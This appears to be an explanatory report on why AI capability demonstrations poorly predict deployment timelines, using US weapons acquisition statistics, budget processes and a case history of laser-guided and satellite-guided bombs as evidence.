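# Why capability demonstrations predict AI deployment timelines poorly

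## What a demonstration shows and how the delay to use is measured

A capability demonstration is a public or documented event in which a system performs a task once or a few times under conditions its builders chose. Deployment lag is the time from that event to a stated level of use, such as the first equipped unit or the point at which the system does most of the work it is suited to. Military and aerospace programs are good for measuring the lag because officials there usually sign and date the decisions to start a program and begin production, as well as the declaration that the first units are ready.

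Every few months, developers show frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) doing something new. Employers, regulators and armed forces then have to guess when it will be in ordinary use so they can plan for it. Errors in either direction cause problems. A ministry that expects a new system in three years may retire its old equipment too early if the system takes fifteen. If a system arrives in three years when a regulator expected it in fifteen, the regulator has no rules ready.

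### What stays untested

In a hypothetical demonstration, a company lands an uncrewed cargo helicopter on an unmarked field three times in one afternoon while an audience of generals watches. The landings show that a machine can pick a safe spot from the air, which a sceptic could previously have denied. But the company chose the field and the afternoon, and nobody has seen how the helicopter handles blowing dust, power lines or livestock. A condition that occurs once in a thousand flights will occur about once a week in a fleet that makes a thousand flights a week. Three landings also don't establish reliability, since a helicopter that crashes one time in ten would get through three landings more often than not.

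Other gaps involve people and money. The engineers who designed the aircraft prepared it that morning, but in service mechanics would do this with a manual and a limited stock of spare parts. The company's best crew supervised the flight, whereas an army would use someone a few months out of training. No enemy jammed the satellite signal. The price of one hand-built prototype is also a poor guide to the cost of building three hundred or keeping them flying for twenty years.

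The US Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the instruction that governs large weapons programs, requires officials to show before full development begins that they have dealt with risk from at least eight sources: technology, threat projections, security, engineering, integration, manufacturing, sustainment (upkeep over the system's life) and cost. A demonstration mainly provides evidence about the technology risk. The instruction also requires programs to build training devices alongside the system. Before production in the largest programs goes beyond a low initial rate, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must report whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable.

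The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, adds questions about upkeep in its guide, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. One is whether the program has a reliability growth plan for finding and fixing faults until the system fails rarely enough. The question only makes sense if a system entering full development normally still fails too often.

Some demonstrations leave much more untested than others. Builders show far more about a prototype by having ordinary soldiers use it in bad weather, while a second team tries to defeat it, than by running it themselves on a clear day.

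### Four dates and three intervals

Four dates mark the path from a demonstration to ordinary use. The years in the table continue the invented helicopter.

| Date | What marks it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability demonstration | The system performs the task once or a few times under chosen conditions | 2000 |
| Program start | A funded effort to build a usable product formally begins | 2006 |
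| Initial operational capability (IOC) | The first units have the system and can operate and maintain it | 2014 |
| Widespread use | The system does most of the work it suits; here, most supply flights to small outposts | 2025 |

It takes six years for the helicopter's program to start, eight more to reach IOC, and another eleven for the helicopter to spread through the army. Its deployment lag is therefore 14 years to IOC and 25 years to widespread use. Official statistics usually report only cycle time, which is the eight years in the middle and leaves out the other 17. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, defines cycle time as the number of months from program start to the planned or actual IOC or an equivalent fielding date.

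All four dates are less precise than they appear. Under the Defense Department's instruction, a program formally starts at Milestone B, the approval of full development. But some programs begin on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding that is supposed to finish within five years, and GAO counts those from the start of the middle-tier effort. Counting the same program from Milestone B could make it look five years faster. The IOC date also depends on a flexible definition. The responsible commander declares IOC when a "defined" organization has its equipment and training and can carry out missions, and that organization may be one squadron or several. Widespread use has no official definition, so each case needs its own measure.

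Demonstrations are the hardest events to assign a date to, because most systems have several. A forecaster who counts from the earliest crude success will find a longer delay than one who counts from the polished public event. Sometimes the best-known demonstration takes place years after the start of the program it belongs to.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers in defense and aerospace rate the maturity of a technology on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). In GAO's version, levels 1 to 3 run from basic principles on paper to a laboratory proof of concept. At level 4 the basic components work together on a bench, and at level 5 they work with reasonably realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment. At level 6 a representative prototype is tested in a relevant environment, which can still be a high-fidelity laboratory. At level 7 a prototype close to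 the planned system works in the setting where the system will be used, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. At level 8 the system exists in its final form and has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has succeeded on actual missions.

By these definitions, most demonstrations that attract attention are at level 6 or 7. The hypothetical helicopter would be at level 7 if the aircraft resembled the planned product and the field resembled a real outpost, and at level 6 if the company had cleared and mapped the site beforehand.

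The nine levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, and they don't convert to years or dollars, so reaching level 7 doesn't mean a system is nearly finished. Moving from level 7 to 8 requires completing the design and the test campaign that qualifies it. Level 9 also comes early in a system's life, since a handful of successful missions is enough to reach it, and a system at that level can still be rare.

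Officials seem to misjudge the lower steps as well. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered the middle-tier pathway with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025, even though the pathway's purpose is speed. Nine programs that entered with several such technologies have made only limited progress in maturing them.

### Milestones B and C

A large US weapons program must pass a series of milestones, and at each one a single official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether it continues. Milestone A lets the program spend money on maturing its technology and comparing prototypes. Milestone B starts full development, in which engineers complete the design, then build and test trial versions. To pass Milestone B, the program must have validated requirements and, if it is one of the largest, full funding in the department's five-year spending plan. Milestone C starts production in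 small numbers, while operational testers examine the units produced. A further decision allows production at the full rate. IOC normally comes after Milestone C.

Milestone B is the expensive commitment, which DAU describes as tying the organization to a specific product, budget profile, choice of suppliers and schedule leading to production. An official who approves it based on a demonstration takes the risk that something the demonstration did not test will fail. That risk is a fair reason for caution and also a source of delay.

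The Pentagon issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy in November 2025 to speed up delivery, and Congress rewrote parts of the underlying law for fiscal year 2026. The milestones remain in place so far. When the Air Force turned its program executive officers into "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026, its memorandum delegated milestone decision authority within the new structure, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

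### The two-year budget lead

A program approved at a milestone still needs funds from a separate yearly process, Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). PPBE typically begins more than two years before the year the Defense Department spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Policy staff set priorities, then each military department proposes a five-year funding plan, which the Secretary of Defense's analysts review. The first year of the plan becomes a budget estimate, which usually goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. Congress appropriates the money for a fiscal year that starts in October.

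Suppose a laboratory has a striking success in January 2027. The budget request for fiscal year 2028 is about to go to Congress, so the earliest realistic target for funding is fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028. That is a wait of 21 months if nothing goes wrong. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports a similar wait for real projects, close to two years from proposal to funding. Late budgets lengthen the wait. When Congress misses the October deadline, it passes a stopgap, and the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) notes that stopgaps generally prohibit new activities from starting.

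The process that causes this delay also gives Congress the information it needs for oversight, according to GAO, and the commission credited it with making leaders consider costs over several years. The commission still concluded that the process is not agile enough to adopt new technology quickly, and recommended replacing it.

### The valley of death

Defense officials use the phrase "valley of death" for the gap between a laboratory that has shown something works and a program office that could turn it into equipment. Acquisition Talk's *Explaining the valley of death in defense technology*, a blog post based on a Defense Acquisition University presentation, places the gap between two parts of the research budget. Laboratories use categories 6.1 to 6.3, which fund science and early experiments. Program offices use 6.4 and above, where prototyping for an actual product begins. Laboratory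 staff pursue a promising technology and expect a use to appear, while program managers need a written requirement before they can ask for money and have little room for failure.

A second Acquisition Talk post, *The “Valley of Death” and the PPBS in defense technology transition*, mainly blames the budget (PPBS is the older name for PPBE). It quotes a Defense Department text acknowledging that a desirable project may stall for 18 to 24 months while it waits for funds. Because budgets follow the calendar while milestones depend on events, a project that matures faster than expected has no money set aside. The post treats problems with requirements and acquisition rules as symptoms of this mismatch.

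A two-year wait for funding explains only a small part of the delay in putting new defense technology to use. The National Research Council's *Accelerating Technology Transition* (2004) reported that moving a new technology into defense systems typically took ten years or more, and GAO now puts the average time to deliver a capability in the costliest programs at over 12 years. The wait can recur, since each new phase needs its own money, but even three such waits would account for only six years.

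A project can also stall when no military department takes responsibility for it. Officials told GAO it was unclear which department would lead development of the Joint Fires Network prototype, so the Pentagon's central research office had to do it. Combatant commanders had at times asked for technologies that were ready but that no department had budgeted for.

In fiscal year 2022, Congress created a fund that pays small and nontraditional suppliers to begin production while their products wait for the regular budget. The fund covers only products that have finished development, so a laboratory prototype does not qualify.

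### Which cases, and what they can show

Ideally a forecaster would have a list of every demonstration in some period, with the date each capability came into use, if it did. The Pentagon's figures do not provide this. Its research office reported that 42 of 50 prototype projects (84 percent) "transitioned" in fiscal year 2023, but according to GAO this meant that a project had passed to a military department's program, not necessarily that soldiers had the prototype. GAO found in 2025 that the department had committed over $16 billion in fiscal year 2024 to prototypes under flexible agreements outside the usual contracting rules, but did not know how many of these agreements had led to production.

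The alternative is to follow individual systems closely. The cases below range from laser-guided bombs and automatic landing to driverless cars and language models in the Pentagon. Each has documented dates for the demonstration and at least one later stage. The cases cover different causes of delay, because a set of cases about late budgets would reveal nothing about certification or how armed forces decide what a new system is for. They include systems that came into use quickly, because selecting only slow ones would guarantee a finding of long delays. They also include systems that are not yet in use, for which the time since the demonstration gives only a minimum lag that grows every year.

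Estimating the average delay between demonstration and use requires records that cover whole portfolios of programs, because even carefully chosen cases favor successes. Well-documented systems tend to be important ones that somebody eventually wanted, and demonstrations that led nowhere often leave little record. Individual cases can still show which obstacle delayed a system and for how long, and whether another system got past the same obstacle faster.

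## How long US weapons programs take on average

Large US weapons programs take about seven to eleven years on average to get from program start to initial operational capability (IOC), depending on the study. The estimates differ mostly because the studies include different programs and start counting at different points. Almost all the evidence concerns major defense acquisition programs, the Pentagon's most expensive class. A program normally enters that class if officials expect to spend more than $1 billion developing it or $4.5 billion buying it, in 2024 dollars. Public data on smaller programs are scarce.

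### What each study found

GAO's July 2026 review covered 75 major programs. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability (IOC) took an average of 132 months (11 years) to do so. Another 17 had not reached IOC and were expected to take an average of 149 months (more than 12 years). The remaining 15 either had no date to report or had a classified date.

Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, found a shorter average of 7.6 years across 128 programs that passed their first milestone between 1979 and 2023 and had reached initial operational capability by April 2025. A quarter reached it within 4.9 years, half within 7.5 and three quarters within 9.8, while the slowest took 21.2 years. Antón also concluded that programs have become faster. The 93 that started at Milestone B before 2010 averaged 8.7 years, and the 18 that started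 there later averaged 5.6. A few programs skip Milestone B and start at Milestone C because their technology is already mature. These averaged 3.5 years, with no significant difference between the two periods.

Two older studies found no long-run trend in cycle times. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covered more than 200 programs started since the early 1960s. Their mean cycle time was 6.9 years and their median was 6.6 years. Among completed programs, cycle time was not significantly associated with start date. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016) found a median of about eight years for about 100 programs and parts of programs, with no trend since the late 1980s. Cycle times did rise among the programs with the largest procurement budgets,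 and Tate suggests that these few visible programs created the impression that all programs were slowing down.

Figures for new aircraft show a much steeper slowdown. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, said in an interview that new aircraft took an average of five years to go from program start to initial operational capability (IOC) between 1945 and 1974. She added that the time had since grown by about five years per decade. By her figures, the F-18 took 11 years, the B-2 took 16 years and the F-22 took 20 years. Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?* reproduces her remarks and traces them to a chart by the analysts Dan Patt and Bill Greenwalt.

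Coleman linked the change to the Pentagon's 5000-series acquisition rules, which she dated to 1975. The blogger disagrees because the same stage gates existed under another name from 1962. The 1975 cutoff also separates the F-16 from the F-18, although both came out of the same lightweight fighter competition. The F-111 reached IOC in about six years but needed several more years of repairs before it was fully operational, so some of the early programs' apparent speed may come from declaring weapons ready too soon.

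The aircraft Coleman named are also famous and difficult ones. Dwyer's mean for all aircraft is only 6.6 years, in a data set that counts upgraded versions separately. Five years per decade poorly describes military aircraft in general, though it may be fair for the most ambitious new designs.

| Source | Programs | Clock starts at | Time to IOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 43 current programs that have reached IOC | Program start, including any middle-tier effort | Mean 11 years |
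| GAO | 17 current programs that have not | Same | Expected mean 12.4 years |
| Antón | 128 programs that reached IOC by April 2025 | Milestone B, or C if the program skipped B | Mean 7.6, median 7.5 years |
| Dwyer | Over 200 programs since the early 1960s | Milestone B or C | Mean 6.9, median 6.6 years |
| Tate | About 100 programs and subprograms | Usually Milestone B, sometimes earlier | Median about 8 years |
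| Coleman, in Acquisition Talk | New aircraft, 1945 to 1974 | New start | Mean 5 years, rising afterwards |

These times are not unusual for complicated machines. Dwyer compared them with rough figures for American industry, where the time to develop a commercial aircraft rose from about four years to seven after 1965, while the time for commercial vehicles fell from about seven years to two. China's J-20 fighter took roughly 15 years and its Y-20 transport about 10, although Dwyer estimated their start dates from press reports.

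### Slow programs in snapshots and in recent samples

GAO's figure of 11 years is higher than the others' seven or eight partly because GAO starts counting earlier for middle-tier programs. Dwyer also counts later versions of a system as separate programs, and these tend to reach IOC sooner than the original.

The choice of programs matters at least as much. Suppose a defense ministry starts two programs every January, one that will take 5 years and one that will take 15, so the true average is 10 years. On any given day, an auditor will find five short programs and fifteen long ones under way, because each long program lasts three times as long as a short one. Those 20 programs average 12.5 years.

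Now suppose an analyst in January 2025 averages the lengths of all the programs that the ministry started from 2010 to 2024 and has since finished. These include the eleven short programs started from 2010 to 2020, but only one long program, started in 2010. The average is about 5.8 years, even though the ministry works at the same speed as before.

GAO's 17 unfinished programs should have a higher average than all programs ever started, because slow programs stay unfinished longer and are more likely to appear in a snapshot. The average for the 43 finished programs is probably too high as well, but by less, since the portfolio also keeps quick programs for as long as they remain in production. Dwyer's data show the same pattern, with unfinished programs that started before fiscal year 2015 having longer predicted cycle times than the actual cycle times of completed programs.

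Antón's post-2010 group has the opposite problem. The study left out every program that had not reached IOC by April 2025, so a program that started after April 2015 could not appear with a cycle time of ten years or more. The slowest program in the group took 9.5 years. Antón does not report how many programs the rule removed, but one candidate in GAO's review is OCX, the Space Force's ground control system for GPS satellites. It spent over 13 years in development before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. The post-2010 group has no space programs, while the older group has eight, which averaged 9.8 years.

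By a rough calculation, leaving out unfinished programs would produce nearly two years of the 3.1-year fall that Antón found, and the other 1.2 years would need another explanation. The calculation assumes that new programs kept the older group's mean of 8.7 years and standard deviation of 3.6, and that they started at a steady rate from 2010 until April 2025. A program that takes *T* years would have finished by April 2025 only if it started in the first 15.25 − *T* years of that period, so a 12-year program has about a third of a 5-year program's chance of being counted. The finished programs would then average about 6.8 years. The estimated effect would shrink if most of the programs started early in the period and grow if most started late.

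Some of the improvement may well be real. Dwyer included older unfinished programs, using their planned dates, and still found that programs started under the 2009 reforms were significantly faster than those started just before. Planned dates tend to slip, though, which would reduce that difference. Antón also warns that the newer programs are few and may be simpler than the older ones. A better test would measure the share of programs started in each period that reached IOC within eight years, counting unfinished programs as failures once eight years had passed. Until someone does this, 7.6 years is a safer figure for a forecaster than 5.6.

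### Optimistic schedules

Programs also tend to finish later than planned. In Dwyer's data, the average program took 31 percent longer than its original estimate, and the median program took 15 percent longer. A program scheduled to reach IOC in seven years would take about eight years with the median overrun and a little over nine with the mean overrun. In *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times*, Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues (2015) found 30 programs started since 2000 that had slipped by more than two years, by an average of 52 months.

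Van Atta and colleagues cite an analysis, done for the Pentagon's operational testing office, of 115 delayed programs. Testing had revealed performance problems in 87 of them. Most delays had several causes, so fixing those problems would not necessarily have put all 87 programs back on schedule.

Tate found that programs with more optimistic initial schedules slipped more. Tate measured optimism as the gap between the average cycle time for a type of system and the program's own estimate, divided by the average. If similar systems take eight years on average and a program's estimate is six, its optimism is (8 − 6)/8, or 25 percent. The percentage slip was usually larger than the optimism. Tate read this as a sign that optimism either has cascading effects or is a symptom of some deeper problem.

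Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because a low estimate produces a high percentage slip even when it doesn't affect the work. If the program estimated at six years takes the ordinary eight, it slips by two years, or 33 percent, which is already more than 25 percent.

Dwyer repeated the test on the larger sample and found a statistically significant but very weak link between optimism and slippage, with optimism explaining about 3 percent of the variation. The report's equation predicts about 26 percent schedule growth for a program with 10 percent optimism and only slightly less, about 25 percent, for a program with none. A forecaster should therefore expect some delay even from a program whose schedule matches the historical average.

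Some estimates are bad because officials choose a delivery date before they know what they are building. According to Tate, the Army's Ground Combat Vehicle had a delivery date for its first production vehicle before it had a design concept. The military services also have an incentive to promise fast delivery when seeking approval for a program.

Tighter central control may counter that incentive. Dwyer found that programs started while the Office of the Secretary of Defense had strong oversight reached IOC 15.6 months sooner on average than those started while the services had more freedom. This fits poorly with the theory that red tape is the main cause of delay, although other things also changed between those periods. Programs started while defense budgets were rising took 9.6 months longer on average, but that difference is too small to rule out chance.

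There may also be a limit to how fast some systems can be developed. Tate describes work by Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, who scored space probes for technical complexity and found that more complex probes consistently took longer to develop. In nearly all the missions that failed, wholly or partly, NASA had tried to develop the probe faster than was typical for its complexity.

Official dates can also stay fixed while the work needed to meet them falls behind. In 2026, GAO found only two programs that had officially delayed initial operational capability (IOC) by more than a year, but eight others had postponed steps that IOC depends on, such as operational testing or a production decision.

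### Programs and demonstrations that led nowhere

Every average so far leaves out the many programs that the Pentagon cancelled before IOC. Tate cites the Army's 2011 Decker-Wagner report, which found that only about a quarter of the Army's spending on development and testing between 1995 and 2009 went to programs that delivered equipment to soldiers. GAO's latest review adds OCX and two other examples. The Army terminated the M-10 Booker armored vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two after more than five years.

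Tate argues that cancelled programs would mostly have taken longer than average, so excluding them makes programs look faster than they are. But if a program was technically impossible or unaffordable, its unfinished schedule is little evidence of how long a workable program takes. That is a reasonable argument for excluding it when managing programs that already look workable. A forecaster watching a demonstration doesn't yet know whether the program that follows will be workable, and has to allow for both possibilities.

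The need also usually outlives the cancelled program, so a cycle time measured from the start of the latest program leaves out the time spent on earlier attempts. The Marine Corps began trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier in 1995, went through two program names and then started again with a third. When Tate wrote in 2016, the Marines did not expect to field one before 2025. The Army had been trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter since 1985.

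Cancellation rates for major programs still understate the problem, because most demonstrations never lead to a major program. Their success rate is hard to measure, even at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but could not establish how many had "transitioned" to military users because DARPA's definitions and records were too inconsistent. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives an example from the review, a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because work on it had continued into further development, while GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

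GAO identified four factors that helped projects succeed, based on a random sample of only ten. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a project started. The other two, working with a future user or other partner and meeting clear technical goals, could be seen only later.

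Other studies do give rates, and the rates look high:

- The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), which DARPA paid for, followed 18 DARPA programs begun in fiscal year 1991 and found that 12 had transitioned.
- GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) covered 20 Pentagon programs that exist to move technology to users. On average they reported success for over 70 percent of their projects.
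- In a 2015 review of the Rapid Innovation Program, which Congress created for the same purpose, GAO looked at projects due to finish by July 2014. Half of the 44 completed ones had transitioned, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

None of these figures measures how often the military ended up using a technology. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies counted a technology as a success once a major development program adopted it, and such programs are often cancelled. In GAO's 2013 review, about a quarter of the projects had moved to organizations such as test centers for more development, and most of the 20 programs did not track what happened afterwards. Most of the programs also chose technologies that were already fairly mature. Nobody has measured the share of ordinary demonstrations that end in regular use, but it is probably well below half.

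A weapon can succeed in a demonstration and still never be deployed. In February 2010 the Airborne Laser, a chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747, destroyed a ballistic missile in flight. This was much stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the weapon worked from an aircraft against a moving target. The Pentagon then ended the program, and no unit ever received the weapon. A forecaster who added Antón's average of 7.6 years to the test date would have expected the first equipped unit in late 2017. Because the Airborne Laser never reached a unit, it has no cycle time and does not appear in any of the averages.

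### From cycle time to deployment lag

A forecaster starting from a demonstration has to add the wait before program start to the cycle time or, if the program is already under way, subtract the years elapsed. To forecast widespread use, the forecaster also has to add the time from IOC to widespread use, which none of these studies measures, and estimate the chance that the system never enters service.

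The period before program start can be long. Van Atta and colleagues studied six programs in detail, including a ship's radar and a jammer for naval aircraft. The military had first stated most of the requirements between 2004 and 2010, and most of the planned IOC dates were in 2020 or later. According to Tate, the Decker-Wagner report advised the Army to expect 6 to 11 years between the formal decision to seek new equipment and Milestone C for new systems that used only proven technologies. IOC normally comes after Milestone C.

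Adding only the two-year budget lead to Antón's median of 7.5 years gives 9.5 years from demonstration to IOC, close to the ten years or more that the National Research Council reported in 2004. The 9.5-year total excludes programs that never reach IOC and any delay before a military department takes up the idea.

Better estimates of the early years are hard to find. Van Atta and colleagues checked the schedule reports that the Pentagon sends to Congress and found no entries earlier than Milestone B. The wait between a demonstration and a program therefore has to be estimated from the histories of individual systems.

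## Laser-guided bombs, 1968 to 2003

Laser-guided bombs reached combat about three years after the US Air Force began funding them, much faster than the average of seven to eleven years for large programs. It then took more than thirty years for guided weapons to come into widespread use, defined here as making up most of the weapons US aircraft released in a major war.

### How the bomb works and what it needs

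A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a light sensor bolted to its nose and movable fins. A crew member in an aircraft points a laser at the target, which scatters the light back upward in a widening cone that crews call the basket. Once the bomb falls into the basket, its sensor detects the laser spot and the fins steer it toward the target. The laser has to stay on the target until the bomb hits, about 30 seconds after its release.

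The first laser designator used in combat, consisting of a laser and its aiming equipment, sat on the canopy rail of an F-4 fighter's rear cockpit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010). The F-4 circled the target in a steady bank at 12,000 feet while other aircraft dropped bombs into the area where they could detect the reflected laser light and steer toward it. This was too dangerous near Hanoi, where guns and missiles were most concentrated.

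The method also needs clear air, because cloud, smoke or haze can block the laser. Crews need new training too. Watts (2007) explains in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* that pilots who had learned to bomb in steep, fast dives tended to release laser-guided bombs where the fins could not steer them to the laser spot. Someone also has to work out beforehand exactly what to hit. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Dragons Jaw* (2021) describes how bombing in Vietnam changed from a pilot's individual skill into the work of teams that included engineers, target specialists and analysts.

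### From test drops to combat

Army engineers in Alabama built a working laser designator between 1962 and 1965. The Air Force started its own program in spring 1965 and paid two companies to build prototype bomb kits, which they demonstrated between mid-1966 and early 1967. Texas Instruments had the cheaper design, so it could afford eight test drops, while its rival made four. Its accuracy improved over the tests, and four of its eight bombs landed within 10 to 27 feet of the target. Most of the parts already existed, including fins adapted from a missile.

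Crews dropped 76 of the bombs in combat between May and August 1968. Watts reports that more than half were direct hits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 2,000-pound version scored direct hits only a quarter of the time and that the 750-pound version was much less accurate. Either result was far better than ordinary bombing. At the start of the war, US bombs had a circular error probable (CEP) of 420 feet, meaning that half of them landed within 420 feet of the aim point. The 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb had a CEP of 20 feet. In 1969 the Air Force dropped 1,601 of that version, and 61 percent were direct hits.

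A fighter squadron in Thailand took on the laser-bombing mission in 1968, the nearest equivalent to initial operational capability (IOC) in this case. The lag from demonstration to first equipped unit was about two years. The kit fitted bombs and aircraft that the Air Force already owned, and the Air Force could try it in combat.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The bridge at Thanh Hoa carried the only railroad running south through the North Vietnamese panhandle. On 3 April 1965, 46 F-105 fighter-bombers attacked it with at least 120 bombs and 32 guided missiles, whose warheads were too small to do much damage. About 300 more bombs the next day failed to bring it down. In 1966 a transport aircraft dropped five large mines into the river to float down to the bridge. A second transport tried the same the following night and did not return. By the time President Johnson halted the bombing of that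 part of North Vietnam in 1968, US forces had flown 871 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Breaking the Dragon’s Jaw* (2011).

The bombing resumed in 1972. On 27 April, cloud prevented the use of laser-guided bombs, but five television-guided bombs closed the bridge to traffic without dropping a span. On 13 May, in clear weather, fourteen F-4s dropped 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 small unguided ones, and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes* (1972), a wire report in Pacific Stars and Stripes, said that no aircraft were lost in the attack and put losses in the earlier raids at 30.

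The bridge was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide. If bombs scatter evenly in all directions around its center, a rough calculation suggests that about one in thirty would hit the deck with a CEP of 420 feet, and about nine in ten with a CEP of 20 feet.

Comparing 14 sorties with 871 still exaggerates the effect of guidance. The laser-guided bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, whereas those dropped in 1965 weighed 750. The count of 14 also includes only the F-4s that dropped bombs, and commanders in 1972 sent many other aircraft to protect the few that carried designators. After the attack, trains stopped for the rest of the year, but the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again, and US aircraft had to return several times.

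### Guided share by war

Between February 1972 and February 1973 the Air Force dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs. Nearly half were direct hits, but laser-guided bombs were still a tiny part of the bombing.

| War | Years after first combat use | Guided share | What the share counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0 to 5 | At most 0.33 percent | Weight of US air ordnance, 1962 to 1973; laser-guided bombs only | Watts |
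| Vietnam | 0 to 5 | Under 1 percent | Munitions; all guided types | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 23 | 8 percent | Munitions; all guided types | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 31 | 35 percent | Munitions; all guided types | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Iraq, 2003 | 35 | 68 percent | Munitions; all guided types, including ship-launched missiles and British weapons | U.S. Air Force |

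The official figures support the 8 percent for 1991. Watts, using the government's Gulf War Air Power Survey, counts about 17,160 guided weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force dropped nearly 160,000 munitions of all kinds, 72 percent of the American total, which implies a total of about 222,000. Guided weapons were therefore 7.7 percent of the total, and laser-guided bombs alone were about 4 percent.

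The 2003 figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which lists 19,948 guided and 9,251 unguided munitions. Excluding British weapons and the 802 Tomahawk missiles launched from ships, 67 percent were guided. The U.S. Air Force history office's page *2003* describes a similar share in Afghanistan, so guided munitions probably reached half of the total there, in 2001 or 2002. The lag from first combat use to widespread use was therefore 33 to 35 years.

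All these shares are based on the number or weight of weapons used, and counting targets instead can give a very different result. In Kosovo, guided bombs were 35 percent of the bombs used but destroyed 74 percent of the targets destroyed. Watts, who led the Gulf War survey's work on the effects of bombing, writes that guided weapons caused most of the visible damage in the target records for 1991. If widespread use is defined as causing most of the damage to fixed targets, the lag was only 23 years.

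It is hard to be sure what guided and unguided weapons each achieved, because crews often attacked the same target with both. GAO calculated in 1997 that each target destroyed in the Gulf War had received an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones, although manufacturers had claimed that one laser-guided bomb was enough. The 2003 report has a similar gap because it did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs (Government Executive, *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign*, 2003).

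### What kept the share low

In 1972 laser designators were scarce. The wing in Thailand that did the laser bombing had 12 aircraft with the cockpit designator and six or seven with a newer underwing pod. The pod swiveled to keep the laser on the target while the aircraft maneuvered, and only the pods were safe enough to use around Hanoi. General John Vogt, who commanded the air campaign, had little prospect of getting more pods that summer. He planned his part of the campaign around the ones he had, two of which were lost in July.

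In 1991 the Air Force had 693 combat aircraft in the Gulf. More than a hundred of them, many of which were F-117 stealth aircraft, could find targets and attack them with laser-guided bombs. Most of the others were limited to unguided bombs or other kinds of guided weapon.

The basic bomb kit cost only $3,000 to $4,000 during the Vietnam War, but the equipment used with it was expensive. A designator pod for the F-16 cost $3.2 million in 1999, more than a hundred complete laser-guided bombs would cost at the prices Watts gives for 2006. In 1985, the Air Force secretary ended the program for a more complicated low-altitude kit because of its cost, with less than a tenth of the planned number in stock. Production later resumed. Aircraft carriers also had little room for guided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War, so commanders saved them for the ground offensive, which lasted only 100 hours. Navy aircraft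 dropped 632 laser-guided bombs in the war, compared with the Air Force's 8,345.

After Vietnam, the Air Force was preparing to fight the Soviet Union in Central Europe. Vogt, who took command of US air forces there, argued in 1975 that laser-guided bombs were poorly suited to European conditions because darkness or very bad weather prevailed for nine months of the year. He had seen the same problem during eleven days of bombing around Hanoi in December 1972, when the weather allowed laser bombing for only one eight-hour period. NATO pilots also expected to fly very low to avoid Soviet radar-guided missiles, but crews had to release the early laser-guided bombs from higher up.

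Slow and incomplete intelligence reduced the value of the bombs that crews did have, because an accurate bomb is wasted on the wrong building or on one already destroyed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports that problems with identifying targets, passing on information about them and judging the damage raised the cost of missions in 1991.

### Satellite guidance and the fall in unguided bombing

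The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) needed neither clear air nor a laser designator. It is a tail kit for an ordinary bomb, with motion sensors and a GPS receiver. The crew enters the target's coordinates before release, and the kit steers the bomb to them through cloud, smoke or darkness. The kits cost an average of about $21,000 each through 2005. They depended on a satellite network that the Pentagon had been building since the 1970s, so much of the cost and delay lay outside the bomb program.

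B-2 bombers first used JDAMs in combat in 1999, over Serbia. Two years later, crews in Afghanistan were using up to 80 a day, and the Pentagon was worried enough about its stockpile of roughly 11,500 kits to pay for a second production line. In Iraq in 2003, the Air Force counted only 17 days of good weather out of 31.

Satellite-guided JDAMs made up 22 percent of the munitions in Iraq, and laser-guided bombs nearly 30 percent. If crews had dropped an unguided bomb in place of every JDAM, the guided share would have been 46 percent rather than 68. Satellite guidance therefore explains how guided weapons became the majority, but it accounts for little more than a third of the rise in their share since 1991.

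Between the two wars, the total number of guided weapons rose only from about 17,200 to 19,900, and the number of laser-guided bombs fell slightly. Unguided munitions fell from roughly 205,000 to 9,251, partly because the second war was shorter and had different aims, and partly because accuracy had improved. A commander who can expect most bombs to hit needs far fewer of them. Intelligence had also become faster, and in 2003 commanders redirected aircraft in flight on 686 missions to attack mobile or other important targets.

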